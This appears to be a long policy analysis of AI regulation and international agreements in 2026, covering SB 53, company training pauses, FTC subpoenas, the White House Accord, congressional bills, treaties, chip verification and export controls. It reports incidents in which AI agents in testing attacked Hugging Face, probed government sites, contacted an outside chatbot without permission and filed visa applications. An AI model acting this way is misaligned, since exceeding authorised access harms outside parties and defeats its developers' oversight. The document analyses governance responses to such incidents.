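Governor Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the first recommendations for updating it are not due until January 2027, months after the incidents. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

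A reporting duty would have made little difference to when the state learned of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to its incident report, and told the public the next day. The gap in SB 53 matters more for incidents that no victim notices, such as the Medicare breach. Audits might have helped more than reports, because an auditor could have found weak controls before the attack. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, makes this argument for SB 1047, but nobody can know what the auditors it would have required would have found.

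### Pauses, a shelved release and outside evaluators

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

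On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and the company stopped the run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

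These decisions probably cost the companies more than most of their earlier pledges. But each company chose when its pause began, what it covered and when it ended. Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to object when it restarted its largest run on 28 August. In the example of a developer that promised to pause, continuing was more profitable. A public scandal changes this because a company that continues may lose customers and face lawsuits, but this reason to pause weakens as the scandal fades.

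A legal requirement may have contributed to one pause. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. A fine of $1 million would hardly explain the decision, but the law made it harder for OpenAI to ignore its own rule.

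In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who are there every day should notice more than those who visit, provided the company does not restrict what they can ask.

OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could investigate about the Hugging Face attack. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their report established how many agents took part and what the agents wrote to each other, but it could not settle what Calvin calls the "open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

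### The FTC's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can ask that question without the companies' agreement. On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the demands, who said each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations. If a company refuses to answer, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to.

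The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices that harm consumers. The incidents fit that authority only loosely, because Hugging Face was not a consumer and OpenAI's agents attacked it during an internal test. The commission would have a better case if it found that a company had told customers its models were under control while its staff knew otherwise. This is presumably why it asked for marketing materials as well as incident records.

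The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can impose an order, typically lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an order from 2012. An order requiring an AI developer to monitor its agents would therefore be a long-term rule that a court could enforce without any new law. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have announced a case against either company.

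### A reporting mandate without a stated penalty

The White House made its own demand five days before the FTC's. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by requiring all AI companies to report and fix such incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this requirement as the task force's first "action".

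The task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. But its statement did not specify how the government would enforce the requirement or what would happen to a company that ignored it, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which relies on the original report, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The mandate is much broader than SB 53 because it covers incidents in which nobody is hurt, but SB 53 sets a deadline in days and a fine, though a small one.

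A company might still obey because it fears what else the administration could do. Earlier in the summer, the government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them. An unwritten threat like this may deter a company, but it also lets officials treat companies they favour more leniently.

### The White House Accord

Ten days before the reporting mandate, on 29 September, Trump and six executives had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The text is a single page and sets out four layers of control:

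1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they identify.

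The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

At first the Accord had no dates either. On 3 December the task force met the companies and agreed some, as Reuters reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
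|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The Accord requires named companies to take specific steps, and an auditor can detect breaches. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and only the board has the power to act. If the auditor finds that a model can escape its test environment, the Accord does not require the company to tell the government or the public. A company can also choose its own auditor and leave the Accord without paying anything. The dates should at least make it easier to check whether the companies have hired auditors, whereas many of the promises of 2023 were impossible to check.

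The Accord could become more enforceable if companies use it in advertising. A developer that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls might be deceiving consumers, and the FTC can act against that. The FTC could not use this approach if the company told customers nothing about the audit. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the task force.

### The dispute over self-policing

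Trump told reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", and he stressed the growth that AI would bring. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that two weeks earlier he had called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and questioned why an industry's leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

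A better argument for the Accord is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have external auditors about three months after signing, a year before Illinois first requires them. Engineers can also change a voluntary standard as soon as they learn of a new danger. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. Ferguson also says he will enforce existing law, so the administration is not relying only on the companies' promises.

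*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called big technology companies' self-regulation "a proven failure" in an interview and asked Congress to act. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much when better models would make hacking incidents more serious. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation to change the race between developers, because their unsafe decisions harm the public. AP also reports that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had already committed to them.

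Pascal's point about the race is the hardest for the administration to answer. The Accord might work well while companies lose little by following its controls. But if an auditor recommends stopping a profitable training run while a rival continues, the company's board has to choose between following the recommendation and protecting its market position, and nobody will penalise the company for continuing the run. The FTC could act later if the company had misled its customers, but that would be too late to stop the run.

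### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed adding penalties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and WLRN describe several bills, which would have different effects if there were another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Compulsory incident reports and audits; the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
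| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down; the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Victims of hacking could sue an agent's operator or developer |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | The federal standards institute would write guidance on tracking and controlling agents |
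| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal safety agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a complete rule, with duties, outside checks, a body with the power to enforce them, and civil or criminal penalties. Under the bill, the commerce department could license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, even on models that a company uses only internally, which would avoid the dispute in Europe over whether the law covers a model in testing. But an attack that hurt nobody might not count as such a risk, so after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, the developer would have to report what happened but the secretary might lack grounds to order a halt.

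Progress in Congress has been slow. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft covering much of AI policy, then split it into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The original draft would also have displaced, for three years, state rules on how developers build models.

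The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Her version would also add audits for AI that helps build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

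She would find it hard to manage without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. At least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats. Bills that have not passed when the old Congress ends in January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

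Bipartisan support is possible, since most of the bills in the table have a sponsor from each party. According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its four steps into law. A bill that only made those steps law and added a penalty would probably be the easiest for Trump to sign.

### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Amodei's September essay also called for AI companies to slow down together, which he thought would need the government's permission. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, customers would wait longer for a better product and have less choice, much as when a cartel limits supply. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges against cartel members, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

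Saying that the agreement is for safety may not help much in court. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Ferguson responded at Georgetown University on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he said these companies were seeking barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption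 Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar response from the administration, although it calls the proposed exemption broad, not narrow.

Others thought a waiver was unnecessary. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Antitrust experts pointed to an earlier statement by American authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few large companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

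The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of coordination. Companies can probably warn each other about a dangerous technique without an antitrust waiver, but an agreement to stop training larger models for six months is much riskier legally. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that some plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and that the regular meetings under the Accord could raise antitrust concerns too. The administration is therefore inconsistent when it sponsors meetings at which six large companies set standards but dismisses their request for legal protection as self-serving.

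Ferguson's suspicion is more convincing for licences and expensive audits, which small competitors may be unable to afford, than for a pause. If the leading companies stopped training, their smaller rivals could catch up unless the leaders also persuaded the government to stop everyone else.

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering a pause itself, because companies that obey a federal law are not conspiring with each other. A waiver would only allow them to agree to a pause, not require one. Someone would still have to inspect each company's computing centres, since a developer that secretly kept training while its rivals had stopped would gain an even larger lead.

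## Agreements between states

An American law that ordered a pause in AI development would not stop a developer in Shanghai. It might not even stop every American developer, since a company can copy its model weights to a server abroad within hours and ask its engineers to relocate. But a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city can't move, and a company that leaves still wants American customers, so American law can regulate what it sells to them. The EU's AI Act already applies to any model on the European market, wherever its developer is based.

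A rival state that declines to adopt similar rules is a harder problem. Its developers may sell mainly at home, or publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Each government can also cite the other as a reason not to regulate.

### Enforcement without a higher authority

No court or police force can compel the United States or China to keep an agreement. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its authority, and the United States and China can each veto sanctions in the United Nations Security Council. States therefore enforce agreements mainly through what they do to each other.

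Under reciprocity, each side keeps an agreement only as long as the other does. Suppose two states agree to limit AI training, and each gains 3 a year while both comply. A state that cheats gains 5 a year until the other notices, after which the agreement collapses and each gets 1 a year. If a government values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, and the other side takes *k* years to notice, then over an unlimited future compliance pays if

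3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ ½

With a discount factor δ of 0.8, the agreement holds if the other side detects cheating within three years. If cheating yields 10 a year instead of 5, the other side has to detect it within one year. If a short lead in AI gave the cheating state a permanent advantage, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it.

Inspection reduces the time it takes to notice that a state is cheating. Trade measures, in which members stop buying from or selling to a state that cheats or stays out, reduce what that state gains by doing so. Denial of supplies keeps a state from getting the materials it would need to break the rules, so it can work even against a state that never agreed to them.

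### Three treaties

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors weigh nuclear material, check it against the state's records, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice if 8 kg of plutonium goes missing, roughly enough for one bomb.

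Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. The inspectors learned the programme's extent after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though states can refuse to sign it. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that samples did not match the plutonium the government had declared. The country announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so inspections gave 14 years' warning but did not prevent the test.

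The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises, which include the United States and China, to accept the same inspections as its other members. An AI treaty on this model would exempt the two countries whose developers matter most.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. AI developers could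 object to inspections on the same grounds. AI is easier to monitor in one respect, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that only a few companies can make, whereas anthrax can be grown in a small laboratory.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members may not trade in these chemicals with non-members, so staying out became more expensive as more states joined, an effect the economist Scott Barrett has stressed. Every UN member eventually ratified it. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet its deadline. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, rich countries paid to close the factories that made them, and production stopped by the end of 2000.

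The protocol is also easy to tighten. Expert panels report at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can then lower the limits on chemicals already covered. The new limits bind every member without a new ratification. The original protocol required rich countries to halve their production of the main chemicals, and within five years members had agreed to end almost all of it. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to revise its compute threshold.

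| | Nuclear safeguards | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How others notice a breach | Inspectors, seals and cameras | Intelligence services and defectors | National reports; anyone can measure the air |
| Consequence | Referral to the Security Council; suppliers may refuse to sell | Complaint to the Security Council | Trade limits, or loss of financial help |
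| How the rules change | Amendment needs all five nuclear powers | Amendment binds only states that accept it | Two-thirds can tighten existing limits for all |
| Notice to leave | Three months | Three months | One year |

The ozone treaty had two advantages that an AI treaty would lack. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, so they could give up the old products and still make money, whereas the only substitute for a frontier model is another frontier model. And when factories in eastern China illegally made a banned chemical in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the atmosphere. A training run leaves no such trace, though its power use may reveal which building it is in.

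### Designs for an international AI body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors include Allan Dafoe and Yoshua Bengio, describes four possible bodies. One would build scientific agreement on risks, another would set standards and might monitor compliance, a third would spread access to the technology, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. The paper leaves open whether one organisation could do several of these jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent for combining inspection with technical help, and states may accept inspectors more readily if they get help in return.

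The same year, Robert Trager, now of the Oxford initiative, and colleagues proposed a body with stronger powers. It would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each government enforces agreed standards on its own developers. Members would refuse to sell chips to an uncertified country or to import goods that rely on its AI. Civil aviation has a somewhat similar system, in which the United States can stop airlines from opening new routes to its airports if their home country supervises them badly. The plan needs fewer international inspectors because national regulators would carry out most of the inspections. But it would be close to impossible to check whether a banned model was used to design or build an imported car, so enforcement would depend mostly on the ban on chip sales.

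The strictest well-known design is a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and restrict research into more efficient methods, because better methods would make any fixed limit less effective. Monitoring research is much harder and more intrusive than having inspectors count chips.

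### What inspectors could verify

Governments can already find most very large data centres from satellite images, power connections and heat, and estimate how many chips they hold. They can also get sales records from the few chip manufacturers. With permission to enter, inspectors could count chips and read serial numbers. Governments cannot tell from any of this whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

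Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to find out in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that every fingerprint matched the record. If a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a hidden run and each leaves usable evidence, a sample of *n* chips catches it with probability

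1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A sample of 44 chips gives a 99% chance of detecting a run that used a tenth of a company's chips, however many the company owns. A sample of 459 is needed for the same chance of detecting a run that used one in a hundred.

The developer does not have to show inspectors its whole model, because a fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the weights. But someone has to repeat parts of the training with the real data and weights to confirm that the training record is accurate. Both governments would have to trust the computers that do this, and neither is likely to trust the other's. Companies also worry about cameras and visitors, because the layout of a data centre can be a trade secret and inspectors may work for a rival state.

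Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually check compliance with agreements on AI through six largely independent methods. These include security features in chips, monitoring devices beside the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. To cheat undetected, a state would have to defeat several methods at once. However, engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against a determined opponent. If states signed a treaty now, they could verify how many chips a country has in large, declared sites, but not reliably what those chips compute.

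Sampling also fails if the chips are not on the register. The evidence on smuggling suggests that a great many would be missing.

### Export controls on chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China without a treaty or China's agreement. Since October 2022 it has required a licence for these exports, and sellers who ship chips without one risk prosecution.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half the median estimate. An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Gaps in customs records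 may also reflect smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Export controls still have a large effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* calculates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and reaches about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of its world total of 20 million. Chinese factories cannot fill the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Export controls with this much smuggling can slow a rival, but they would be a poor basis for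 a treaty that depended on knowing where the chips are.

The law itself had a gap for rented chips. Its rules covered shipments, so a Chinese company could legally use chips in Singapore over the internet. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, another think tank, expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

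On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running all year at 40% of their rated speed, those chips could perform a little under 10²⁵ operations. A customer just below the limit would therefore need more than ten years to reach California's threshold.

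The limit applies to a single site or to linked sites, so a Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres to run its models, though it could not train one large model across them without linking them. The rule is better designed to handle suppliers' ignorance. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes.

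Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and reports on the chips. The US government says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, except that one government wrote the rule and can change it alone.

Other countries can retaliate with restrictions of their own. China threatened countermeasures within days, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Allies may also refuse to help. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, whose foreign minister rejected an American bill to tighten such exports to China and said export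 controls were a Dutch decision, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

Restricting chip sales to China may also make later restrictions less effective. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese commentators who expect more curbs to push their country's companies towards self-sufficiency. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose both the leverage it gets from withholding chips and the sales records that would help to verify a treaty.

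### The Council of Europe convention

The first AI treaty meant to be legally binding came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. No signatory ratified it in the first year.

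Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must make sure that public authorities respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. They must assess risks, give people a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses. For private companies, a government can apply the same duties or choose "other appropriate measures", which leaves it a lot of freedom.

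The convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, so a government could dispute whether the convention covered them.

Each party to the convention reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. Nobody can inspect or fine a country, and a party can leave on three months' notice. The convention is binding under international law, but a government that broke it would face little beyond criticism from the other parties. It could matter more in national courts, where judges may use it to interpret domestic law.

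### Shared evidence

States have found it easier to share evidence than to accept duties. The second International AI Safety Report, again led by Bengio, appeared in February 2026. It involved more than 100 experts and was backed by over 30 countries and international organisations. China supported it, but Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine that the United States did not.

The International AI Safety Report reviews what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well precautions work. It deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about regulation accept the same description of the facts. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels do similar work, but they report to a meeting of member states that can vote to tighten limits on ozone-depleting substances. There is no equivalent meeting for the AI report, so a government can praise it without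 acting on it.

A shared account of the evidence would still be useful to negotiators. If two governments already agree on how to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, they can go straight to negotiating what limit to set. The absence of the United States matters because most of the models that negotiators would want to test are American.

### The US–China dialogue

Official talks between the United States and China on AI resumed in May 2026 for the first time since 2024, according to IANS, an Indian news agency. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials described a session during trade talks in September as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their wording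 on the timing of the next exchange differed slightly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising it "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026".

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and both governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

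The United States has only partial requirements for developers to report AI incidents. SB 53 would not make a developer report an agent that broke into a Chinese ministry's computers unless somebody was hurt, and the White House's broader October mandate has no stated penalty. Both sides also need staff to answer messages. OpenAI's warning to Australia sat in an inbox for public tips for almost 36 hours. A delay that long would be dangerous if the victim were a nuclear power trying to work out who was attacking it.

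A government that quickly reports an accident through the channel may stop a rival from treating it as an attack. But the report also reveals what the model can do and where its controls failed. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different limits. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contained the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how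 anyone would monitor it. Verification would be unusually hard because the records would look the same whether a human thought about each machine recommendation or approved it in two seconds. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that September's modest results might be close to the most the US-China relationship allowed, VOA reports. He argued that China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, but he still thought that talking could help both sides understand the risks. The two countries also disagree about where wider rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing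 to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Before Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, including by sharing ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. By early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of the dialogue or a working incident channel. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce between their countries expires less than a month later, on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
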